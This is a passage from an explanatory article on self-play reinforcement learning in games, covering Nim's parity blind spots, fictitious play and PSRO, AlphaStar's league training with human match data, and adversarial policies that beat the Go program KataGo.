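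| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first four rows have an even number of ones in every column, so removing the last row leaves the opponent in a losing position.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. Judging a Nim position depends on parity, whether a count is odd or even, which is notoriously hard for neural networks to learn. Hiding even a small part of the position can make any guess about who is ahead worthless, whereas a player who sees half the board in chess or Go can usually make a reasonable guess. The training signal is also noisy, because the program labels every position by who eventually won, even if the winner was losing until a late blunder. And if the network can't tell good moves from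 bad, the search gets no useful guidance and produces poor moves for the network to learn from.

The program trained on boards of five, six and seven heaps. Zhou and Riis then tested whether its network could distinguish winning positions from losing ones, where guessing would be right about half the time.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Correct judgements of who is winning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
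| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

The network was wrong on about one position in ten with five heaps and about half with seven. Yet the program's rating against its own earlier versions generally rose during training, though it levelled off with seven heaps, so anyone looking only at the rating would have seen an improving player.

More search didn't always help. With five heaps, the network gave the winning first move a probability of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the largest heap, which loses. The winning move is to take seven, but after more than four million simulated lines of play, the program had spent almost none of its search on that move.

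An opponent who goes first can reach the second position in one move, by taking two counters from the heap of 7. That move is a mistake because it leaves the program in a winning position, but the program then makes its own mistake and is losing again. Copies of the program that nearly always open by taking the heap of 9 would seldom reach this position in self-play.

Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every position. A champion can have many blind spots and still be unbeatable in practice, as long as opponents cannot force it out of the positions it knows how to play.

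Nim is a poor model for Go or Dota 2 in one important respect, its dependence on parity. Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to see whether the trouble came from self-play or from the network. In one, they replaced the network with a lookup table with a separate entry for each position. On the five-heap board, the table picked the best move about twice as often as the network had. In the other, they gave each player their own heaps, which removes parity from the game, and the original network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. They conclude that the main problem is the network's difficulty with parity. Limited coverage of positions may also contribute, because the table improved as it visited more of them and still got about a fifth wrong at the end.

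Training on human games would not obviously solve the problem with Nim, since a network that imitated perfect players would still have to learn parity. Zhou and Riis also tested only one kind of network and say they have not proved the task impossible for AlphaZero-style methods. Queen Mary University of London, where Riis works, says in its summary of the research that the results do not diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

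Chess programs also have some blind spots. Zhou and Riis describe a game against the engine Stockfish in which Leela Chess Zero missed a forced checkmate in five moves. It still hadn't found the mate after examining more than a million positions, although a conventional engine would typically find it almost at once. The network had given the key move a probability of 16.5%, so the program hadn't ruled it out.

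### Training against more than the latest copy

Researchers who want better artificial opponents accept that self-play can go wrong in these ways, but they don't think the fix has to involve people. The simplest fix is to train the agent against a pool of its old versions. If it has forgotten how to beat rock, losing to an old version that plays rock pushes it to relearn paper.

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed around 1950, makes this systematic. Each round has three steps:

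1. Average all the policies produced so far, giving each the same weight.
2. Find the best response to that average.
3. Add the response to the collection and start again.

For a game with a single move, the average after round $k$ is

$$\bar{\pi}_k = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)\bar{\pi}_{k-1} + \tfrac{1}{k}\,\beta_k,$$

where $\beta_k$ is the best response to $\bar{\pi}_{k-1}$. In longer games, the weights also have to reflect how likely each policy is to reach the position in question. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock and settling ties in favour of the less-used move, the method goes as follows:

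| Rounds | Rock, paper, scissors played so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 4, 2, 3 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 4, 5, 3 | 0.08 |

The newest policy is always a single move with an exploitability of 1, and it cycles forever while only the average policy improves. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average converges to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The method also tolerates approximate best responses, which makes it suitable for machine learning, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains.

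*Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, generalise this idea. Fictitious play gives every old policy the same weight, including the hopeless early ones. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer choose the weights, typically on the basis of how the policies do against one another:

1. Start with one policy for each player, usually one that acts at random.
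2. Play the policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each move is a choice of policy, and work out how often to use each one, for example by finding the equilibrium.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those frequencies.
5. Add the new policy to the pool, play the missing match-ups and return to step 3.

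The "oracle" is the training run in step 4, which is supposed to return a best response. The final result is a weighted pool of policies, from which the agent draws one for each game.

Several older methods differ only in the weights they use in step 3. Putting all the weight on the newest finished policy gives the procedure that cycled through rock, paper and scissors. Equal weights on the older policies give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give the double-oracle method. Double oracle solves rock-paper-scissors quickly. If the pool contains only rock, the response is paper. When the pool contains rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the response is scissors. Once the pool contains all three moves, the equilibrium is the uniform mix, and no response can improve on it.

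Lanctot and colleagues measured how badly agents can overfit to the opponents they learn with. In a simple laser-tag game, they trained pairs of networks in separate runs that differed only in their random seed, then paired networks from different runs. Average reward fell by 34% on the smallest map and 72% on the largest. A faster, approximate version of PSRO reduced these losses to about 6% and 15%. Two other games showed hardly any loss under ordinary training, apparently because players had little need to respond to one another. Laser tag is not zero-sum, so these figures measure how poorly agents adapt to unfamiliar opponents, not how exploitable they are.

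Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and its approximation with a neural version of fictitious play in Leduc poker. The PSRO methods improved faster at first, but fictitious play ended with lower exploitability. The PSRO methods won more against fixed opponents, probably because their policies had learned to exploit flawed play.

### When cycles matter

Training against a pool of opponents is unnecessary if an agent that beats its latest copy always beats the earlier ones too. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and the result of a match is the difference between the two agents' ratings. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents are exactly offset by its losses to others.

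Suppose agents A, B and C have ratings of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and each winning margin is the difference in ratings plus a cyclic part. The cyclic part adds 0.3 for B against A, for C against B, and for A against C. B then beats A by 0.4 and C beats B by 0.4, but C loses to A by 0.1 despite having the highest rating. If each new agent's rating rose by 0.2 instead, C would beat A by 0.1 and the cycle would disappear. Plain self-play works as long as each update improves general skill enough to outweigh these rock-paper-scissors effects.

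Balduzzi and colleagues tested the algorithms on games where cycles dominate. One was Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas. Whoever puts more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. 5-5-0 beats 4-3-3, 7-1-2 beats 5-5-0, and 4-3-3 beats 7-1-2. Self-play did worst when the researchers counted only its final agent. When they counted every agent it had produced, it slightly outperformed both fictitious play and double oracle in Blotto, and in a second game it stayed last but by a smaller margin. Much of self-play's disadvantage therefore came from discarding old versions.

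A new form of PSRO performed best in both games. It trains each useful agent only against opponents it already beats or ties. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that fixing weaknesses directly can make a pool less varied. For example, training rock against paper makes it more like scissors. Training each agent to get better at what it already does well keeps more styles in the pool. That improves the pool as a whole, although an individual member may remain easy to beat.

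Most games that people play for fun are less cyclic than Blotto. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose modeling such games as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, and widest at middling skill, where many styles counter one another. It narrows again near the top, where strong players beat nearly all weaker styles.

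Part of their evidence is a proof that very long cycles exist. Before the result of a game is settled, players can use their moves as a code to identify themselves. One can then write strategies that exchange identities and win or lose on purpose according to any chosen table of results. Go leaves room for at least 1,000 bits of signalling, so it has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. No person would play like this, but the proof shows that collecting every strategy in a cycle is hopeless.

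Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents for each of several small games by varying a search program's random seed and how far it looked ahead, and found the spinning-top shape. They then simulated training with pools of different sizes. Each step replaced the oldest member with the weakest available strategy that beat the pool on average. Training with small pools cycled, but in almost all the games that people actually play, it reached the strongest strategies once the pool exceeded a critical size. A purely transitive game required only one opponent, while no pool size was enough in an artificial game made entirely of cycles.

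If this picture is right, an agent most needs a varied pool of opponents while its skill is middling. Search, a good network design or initial training on human games can place it above that level, where simpler training is enough. That would help explain why AlphaZero, which searches before every move, succeeded without a specially built set of opponents.

The picture is less reassuring about blind spots among the strongest agents. The strategies in these experiments came mostly from ordinary search programs, so they may not include an unusual style that beats a strong agent. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent which seems to lose to everything may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that rock is useless. Later attacks on Go programs were a much harder test of the picture's narrow top.

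### What better opponents cost

Fictitious play can converge very slowly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that its exploitability shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds, so that 100 times as many rounds would make it ten times smaller. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), researchers have confirmed this rate for a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors. But it does not hold for every game. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Wang (2025) constructed a game with ten moves a side in which exploitability falls no faster than $t^{-1/3}$, so a tenfold reduction takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) proves that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. These games are worst cases, and convergence may be much faster in a typical game. With neural networks, however,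 each round may be a full training run, so even 100 times as many rounds is usually infeasible.

PSRO may need fewer rounds, but each one takes a lot of computation. A new policy that starts from scratch has to relearn the basics of the game before it can exploit anything. In the worst case, the pool must also include every strategy in the game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The double-oracle method had to divide a fixed amount of training among many separate responses, which may be one reason it did poorly in most of the games Rudolph and colleagues tested.

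The table of results also grows quickly. A pool of 100 policies for a symmetric two-player game has 4,950 different pairings, and playing 1,000 games for each takes almost five million games. With $n$ players and $K$ policies per player, the full table has $K^n$ entries, which is a million for three players with 100 policies apiece. Lanctot and colleagues' approximate version avoids storing the table by training a fixed number of policies in parallel and estimating the weights as it goes, but it loses some accuracy. Researchers are still trying to reduce both computational burdens, judging by the titles of *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026).

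The designer also doesn't know how large the pool has to be. Czarnecki and colleagues say there is no simple way to find out without going through the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. In practice, designers stop when new training runs no longer find a policy that beats the pool, although those runs, like any exploiter's training, may have been too short.

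That uncertainty matters most for missing coverage and shared error. Lanctot and colleagues note that responses to an equilibrium mixture may not learn to play well in parts of the game that the mixture never reaches, and they counter this by giving every old policy some minimum chance of being the opponent. League training goes further by adding exploiters to the pool. Both methods widen the range of opponents, but every opponent still comes from the same kind of learning process. In the strategy-game example, a run that trains to beat the agent has a better chance of discovering the hidden base than ordinary self-play does, because the agent it trains against doesn't change. But if its early attempts at the hidden base also win only 20% of their games, it too will probably learn a different strategy.

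## The case for adding human match data

The main argument for human data is that a large community of players has already found strategies that an agent exploring at random would almost never reach. People who have played a strategy game for years may already know a tactic like the hidden base, which an exploiter would probably miss, and records of their matches show how to carry it out.

Suppose people use the tactic in 1% of recorded matches and play it well. An agent that imitates them will try it about a thousand times as often as the self-play copy did. If the tactic wins more often for the agent than its other plans do, training makes it more common, and the opposing agent has to learn a defence. This can work even if people play imperfectly, as long as they try many tactics and play them well enough to show how effective they are.

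The best-known agent built on this argument is AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build a base and an army. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so training discourages it from building them. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to make a precise sequence of decisions over thousands of steps, with about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step.

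### How human matches enter training

The simplest way to use human matches is to train a starting policy on them, as in AlphaGo. Once reinforcement learning begins, nothing keeps the agent close to human play, so it can drop a strategy within days if that strategy loses to the current copy of itself.

Designers can prevent some of this loss with a human anchor. They keep a frozen copy of the network trained to imitate human play, and penalise the learning agent throughout training for straying from it. In Diplomacy and driving, designers use the same method mainly to keep agents compatible with people.

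Strategy labels give the designer more control. A network that imitates thousands of players learns a blend of their plans and may rarely carry out an unusual one from start to finish. The designer can label each recorded game with a summary of the player's plan, such as the order in which they put up buildings, and give the network that label as an extra input. During reinforcement learning, the agent receives a label drawn from human games and earns a small reward for following it, so it keeps practising plans that it would not choose on its own.

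A network trained to imitate human players can change the opposition an agent faces in training, either as a fixed opponent or as the starting point for an exploiter. Anchors and labels have some of the same effect in self-play, because the opponent is a copy of the agent, so keeping the agent close to human play also makes its opponent more human-like.

### What an anchor does to the policy

For a single decision, a short formula describes the effect of an anchor. Write $h(a)$ for the probability that the human policy gives to move $a$, and $q(a)$ for the average result after that move. The agent chooses its policy $\pi$ to maximise

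$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{h(a)}.$$

The first sum is the expected result. The second is the divergence from the human policy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of its penalty. These are the first two terms of the magnetic mirror descent rule, with the human policy as the reference.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ must therefore equal the same constant $c$ for every move:

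$$q(a) - \lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{h(a)} + 1\right] = c.$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$, and choosing $c$ so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{h(a)\,e^{q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b h(b)\,e^{q(b)/\lambda}}.$$

The agent multiplies each human probability by a factor that grows with the move's value. A large $\lambda$ makes these factors nearly equal, so the agent plays like a person. A small $\lambda$ makes them very unequal, and the best move dominates. Suppose people strongly prefer the worst of three moves:

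| Move | Human probability | Value | Agent with $\lambda = 0.1$ | Agent with $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.84 |

People who play this way average 0.53, while the agent with $\lambda = 0.1$ averages 0.56. It has moved from the most popular choice towards a better one. It still plays A and B regularly, so its copies keep practising against both. But it plays the best move only 3% of the time, because people hardly ever play that move.

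With $\lambda = 0.01$ the agent averages 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.65, but it now plays A only about once in 56,000 decisions. If many people start a plan with A, the agent may forget how to respond to it, because its copies have almost stopped playing A.

A move overtakes one that people play $k$ times as often only if its value is higher by more than $\lambda \log k$. People play B 29 times as often as C, so C's value must exceed B's by more than 0.34 when $\lambda = 0.1$ and by more than 0.034 when $\lambda = 0.01$. The actual difference is 0.05, so C overtakes B only at the smaller $\lambda$.

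The formula also limits how much the agent loses when people rarely play the best move. Its average result falls short of that move's value by at most $\lambda \log(1/h)$, where $h$ is the human probability of the move. If people play the move once in a million times and $\lambda = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.14. But if the human policy gives a move a probability of exactly zero, the anchored agent never plays it, however good it is.

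All this assumes that the agent knows the value of each move. In practice, it estimates these values by playing, and the values change as its opponents change. The anchor therefore affects how often the agent tries a move during training, as well as how often it plays that move at the end of training.

### AlphaStar's human games

AlphaStar used human matches in all four ways. Its designers trained one network for each of the game's three races, which have different units and buildings, to imitate human play in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. When both sides played Protoss, one of the races, this further training raised the win rate against the hardest built-in opponent used in the tests from 87% to 96%. Before any reinforcement learning, the imitating agents ranked above 84% of human players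 on the public ladder.

Each recorded game also supplied a strategy label, which listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made and the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The designers hid the label in 10% of the imitation training so that the network also learned to play without one.

Reinforcement learning then started from these networks. The agents' main reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a penalty discouraged them from diverging from the imitated policy. In some games, the agents meant for final use also received a label and got extra reward for matching its build order and mix of units.

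### League training

The opponents came from a league, a growing pool of frozen agents. Twelve agents trained at the same time and regularly added copies of themselves to the league, which held almost 900 agents after 44 days.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Return to the imitated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
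| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or earlier versions while it is still losing heavily | Each time it adds a copy to the league |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | A 25% chance each time it adds a copy |

The league was meant to produce the main agents, one for each race. Main exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters were trained to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat. A copy of an exploiter joined the league once the exploiter won more than 70% of games against its targets or reached its time limit. Exploiters themselves did not have to be robust. Training repeatedly reset them to the policy learned by imitating humans, so each new search for a weakness started from human play.

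The league drew past opponents more often if the learning agent struggled to beat them. If the agent beat opponent $B$ with probability $x_B$, the chance of drawing $B$ was proportional to $(1 - x_B)^p$, where $p$ controls how strongly the draw favours difficult opponents. Vinyals and colleagues call this prioritised fictitious self-play.

Suppose the pool holds 100 opponents. The agent beats 99 of them 95% of the time, but the last one uses an exploit and wins 90% of its games against the agent. If opponents are drawn uniformly, the agent faces the exploit in 1% of games, and fixing the weakness would raise its average win rate by less than one percentage point. With $p = 2$, it faces the exploit in about 77% of games, so fixing the weakness would raise its average win rate far more. Main exploiters could also use the weighting $x_B(1 - x_B)$, which favours opponents of similar strength,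 because an agent learns little from opponents that always beat it.

The finished main agents reached Grandmaster, the ladder's top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of players. They played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues note that this does not directly measure how easily an opponent could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games.

### What AlphaStar's ablations measured

An ablation removes part of a system to see how much worse it gets. The AlphaStar ablations ran on one map, with Protoss against Protoss, for about $10^{10}$ training steps. They used only main agents unless an experiment tested something else. The results are in Elo, a rating scale on which a higher number predicts more wins.

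| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitated policy | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the human anchor | 1,400 |
| The same, plus strategy labels | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent rated below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent (418). Starting from human play made by far the largest difference. But when human play was only a starting point, reinforcement learning added just 84 points to imitation, while keeping the agent anchored to human play during training added another 380. This result fits the idea that an unanchored agent soon loses useful strategies. If human games had only provided a head start, the anchor should have made little difference or even held the agent back.

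Another experiment varied the opponents and also measured forgetting, using the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, drawn evenly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current copy, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

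Plain self-play came within 21 points of the strongest method, but it lost to one of its past versions more often than it won. All four agents used human data, so the anchor and labels alone were not enough to prevent forgetting.

Exploiters improved both the main agents' rating and the league's robustness. Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. To measure robustness, Vinyals and colleagues matched whole leagues against each other. Each side could mix its agents as it liked, and the score was the expected result when both sides mixed optimally. A league of main agents alone scored 6%, one with main exploiters 35%, and one with both kinds of exploiter 62%. This score reflects only weaknesses that some agent in the leagues had learned to exploit.

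Human data made the agent much stronger within a fixed amount of training, and a wider choice of opponents made it stronger and more robust. These results don't show whether human data made it more robust, because Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of removing human data only in Elo. They also don't show what exploiters could do without human data, since every exploiter started from the imitated policy. The opponents used to calculate Elo also came from training that used human games, which may have favoured agents familiar with human strategies, but a rating of 149 is too low for that to be the main explanation.

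The full league provides some evidence about robustness. The main agents improved steadily against 17 agents trained separately to follow particular human strategies. Among the league's Protoss players, the researchers counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Later main agents consistently beat earlier ones, as expected for strong players under the spinning-top picture.

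The main exploiters also did worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But exploiters would also do worse if they had become too weak to find the remaining faults. Huang, Wu and colleagues reimplemented the league in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) and argued for the second explanation. They also examined AlphaStar's published ladder games and found that Grandmaster players had beaten it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player secretly builds gun towers next to the opponent's base.

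The cannon rush closely resembles the hidden base in the strategy-game example. AlphaStar's designers knew about it and had cited it as an example of the strategies in their robustness test. The presence of the cannon rush in human play was therefore not enough to remove AlphaStar's weakness to it. Huang and colleagues blame this weakness on AlphaStar rarely sending units to see what its opponent was building. Without such scouting, a player won't notice the towers in time, even if it knows how to stop them.

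### Cheaper and better-directed exploiters

AlphaStar's league used thousands of specialised processors, and scaling it down can narrow the agents' strategies as well as weaken their play. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, tried to reproduce the league for games between Zerg, another of the races, while generating games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. They kept the imitation stage, the anchor and both kinds of exploiter. In several attempts, the main agent still came to rely on one of two early attacks within a few days, and the whole league used few kinds of units. Han and colleagues suspect that the league had explored too little.

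To solve this, they used human games to create more varied opponents. They divided the recorded games by unit or strategy, trained a separate imitator on each group and used these imitators as starting points for specialised exploiters. Other exploiters resumed training from older ones that still won between 20% and 50% of their games against the main agent.

After a week of training, the new league as a whole was only slightly stronger than the small copy of AlphaStar's league, but its main agents were clearly stronger and more robust. This is better evidence than AlphaStar's Elo figures that human data can help with blind spots, because the data was used to build the opponents and the main agents improved. However, Han and colleagues introduced both kinds of exploiter together, so the specialised imitators may account for only part of the improvement.

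Huang and colleagues kept AlphaStar's strategy labels but used them to direct the exploiters. One kind of exploiter started from the current main agent and refined a plan that was already winning, to find weaknesses in how the main agent handled units. Another started from the imitated policy and practiced a plan that the main agent had failed to carry out. It earned a reward for each correct building or unit until its first mistake, so it could not skip an essential part of the plan and keep collecting rewards for the easy ones. Each exploiter kept its label until its next reset, which gave it time to learn the plan properly.

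The resulting agent, ROA-Star, used 64 graphics processors for each learning agent and ran 2,400 games at once, compared with AlphaStar's 16,000. It won 35 games and lost 30 against four professionals. It drew two of the three 20-game series 10–10, so opponents who had time to adapt could match it. Because Huang and colleagues also trained the agent to predict its opponent's hidden buildings and rewarded it for useful scouting, the results don't isolate the effect of the new exploiters.

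Designers can also make exploiters cheaper without any human games. An exploiter's target is a frozen network that estimates how well it expects to do from each position. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, give the exploiter a reward for reaching positions that its target considers bad:

$$r_{\text{exploiter}} = r - \alpha\gamma \max_a Q_{\text{target}}(s', a).$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward, $s'$ is the next position, and $Q_{\text{target}}$ is the target's estimate of its own future result. $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the extra reward, which stops when the game ends. The exploiter gets feedback after every move instead of waiting for the final result.

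They tested the method in For Honor, a sword-fighting game made by Ubisoft, where several of them work. Their league used no human data and only one type of exploiter. In each of three 24-hour runs, the new exploiter learned to beat 11 successive main agents at least 85% of the time. Two versions with handmade rewards, one for hitting and one for avoiding hits, learned to beat nine in their best runs, and the ordinary exploiter beat fewer.

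The main agent trained against the new exploiters beat the one trained against ordinary exploiters in 80% of 1,000 games, and won at least 66% of its games against each of the other two agents. These figures compare the best run of each method and measure strength against three particular agents, not exploitability.

The method has a drawback for finding blind spots because it relies on the target's own estimates of its position. If the target wrongly rates a position as safe, the extra reward will steer the exploiter away from an attack that would work. Bairamian and colleagues expect these estimates to be inaccurate, so they give them a small weight and keep the reward for winning. In Connect 4, an exploiter that learned only from its opponent's flawed estimates failed to learn the game, while one that combined them with the real result learned quickly.

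### Generals.io with and without human games

Overlapping teams built two agents for Generals.io, one that started from human games and one that did not. Straka and Schmid (2025) describe the first in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*. They started with 347,000 recorded games and kept 16,320 that were recent, reasonably short and involved at least one strong player. After three hours of imitation training, their agent could beat mediocre players, but it was narrow and easy to exploit.

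They then improved it in three steps and played 2,000 games between each pair of agents. Self-play alone produced the overly aggressive agent mentioned earlier, which still beat the imitator in 69% of games. Adding rewards for gaining land, army and castles produced a second agent, which beat the aggressive one in 72% of games. Training against a pool of three past versions produced a third, which beat the second in 70% of games. The win rate against the imitator was 74% with or without the pool, so a test against that one human-like opponent would have missed the improvement.

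In this case, starting from human games didn't prevent a blind spot. The agent began with examples of patient play but abandoned that style once aggression worked against copies of itself. Straka and Schmid used human games only as a starting point, so their result is weak evidence about how an anchor would have affected the agent.

The 2026 agent by Straka and colleagues, which easily beat the earlier one, used no human games. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) explains that the first project needed human games to get started because its simulator was slow. The new simulator ran thousands of times faster, and the second agent trained on 260 billion time steps, compared with about 143 million samples for the first.

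The two agents differed in more than their use of human games. They had different networks and simulators, and most of the first agent's network stayed frozen after imitation, so reinforcement learning adjusted only the parts that chose moves and predicted results. The first agent may have been weaker because it could not revise what it had learned from people, because it had played far fewer games, or both. Nobody has published a comparison that gives both versions the same network and training time and varies only the human games.

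The closest such comparison is between agents trained with and without the extra rewards, which are another way of giving an agent human knowledge. Straka and colleagues trained four agents of each kind. After 24 hours, the agents with the rewards led by 150 Elo on average. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 90, and the best agent without the rewards had overtaken two of the agents with them. The final agent trained on about ten times as many frames, so the lead might well have shrunk further. If human games work the same way, their main benefit is faster training.

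AlphaStar's ablation doesn't rule this out for StarCraft. The agent without human data was very weak after $10^{10}$ steps, but nobody reported results after a thousand times as many. Even so, saving computation matters a great deal when training without human data would take more than is available. Generals.io is simple enough to simulate at tens of millions of steps a second on one graphics processor, whereas AlphaStar had to run the full commercial game on thousands of machines.

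### Human errors and omissions

Many of the raw Generals.io games had two idle players, and a network that imitated those games learned to do nothing. Designers therefore filter the records. Han and colleagues' imitation agent beat a built-in StarCraft opponent in 68% of games when trained on the original records, and in 90% when they gave some games more weight than others.

However, filtering games for strength can leave out unusual play. Winning games by top players contain fewer of the crude tricks that weaker players use, and an agent may never have seen those tricks. A designer who wants both a strong starting policy and varied opponents may need to select different games for each.

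Reinforcement learning can correct many errors inherited from human data, as AlphaStar's rise from the top 16% of players to the top 0.2% shows. This is harder when the agent is kept close to a weak imitator of human play. Han and colleagues' imitator was weaker than AlphaStar's and lost some games to players two leagues below Master. They concluded that constantly keeping the main agent close to it slowed improvement. After 42 days, they added a penalty for straying from how the agent itself had played about 12 hours earlier, and progress sped up.

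The formula shows why a moving anchor is less restrictive. Suppose the agent reaches the policy for $\lambda = 0.1$, adopts it as the new anchor and repeats the process. If the move values stay the same, each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{q(a)/0.1}$ again. After ten rounds, the agent has reached the policy for $\lambda = 0.01$ and plays move C 84% of the time. A moving anchor prevents sudden changes but doesn't preserve human strategies for long.

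Strategies that people have never tried are a harder problem, because human records don't contain them and anchoring the agent to human play makes it less likely to discover them. In a league like AlphaStar's, the exploiters also start from the imitated policy, so they may overlook the same things as the main agent. An agent that starts from human play can still discover new strategies, however. Straka and Schmid's agent learned evasive army movements that the researchers had not seen even from the top players. It learned them because they won games against its own copies. Training would not push the agent in the same way to fix a weakness that neither people nor its copies ever attack.

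## Do weaknesses survive at superhuman strength? The evidence from Go

Go programs turned out to have a weakness of this kind. Too little training is a poor explanation, because the programs were already far stronger than any person. The minimax argument also applies to Go, so if enough self-play removes blind spots in practice, it should do so there.

### KataGo and the groups it has to judge

KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu first released in 2019, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. As in AlphaGo Zero, a search improves on the network's moves, and the network then learns from the search. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo's strongest network of mid-2022 had learned from some 57 million games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go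 AIs*, estimate that it played like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than about 128 visits.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points that the opponent cannot fill at once. A cyclic group forms a ring around enemy stones. An opponent who surrounds the ring from outside can fill its liberties and capture it, provided the stones inside stay on the board long enough. Players can miss this danger because the ring is large and cuts off the stones inside, which makes it look secure.

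### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker began with random weights and a network about a fiftieth the size of KataGo's. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers needed to run KataGo but not to inspect its weights. Because a beginner would never win a game against the finished KataGo, the attacker started against an early version. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to KataGo with more search.

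Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the scoring rules in use KataGo received no points for territory that still contained stray enemy stones. After its last move, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99.5%, although it won only 1.2% of those games. The researchers had switched off KataGo's features for following human scoring customs, which some observers suspected were the cause of its losses. KataGo defeated this attacker when given a modest amount of search or a hand-written rule against early passing.

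With that rule in place, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure and found a much more serious weakness. The second attacker captures cyclic groups. It took 2,223 processor-days, meaning days of work for one Nvidia V100 chip, or about 14% of the researchers' estimate for KataGo. It played fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo had. These are its results with the passing rule removed again:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
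|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The attacker itself used only 600 visits. At ten million, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

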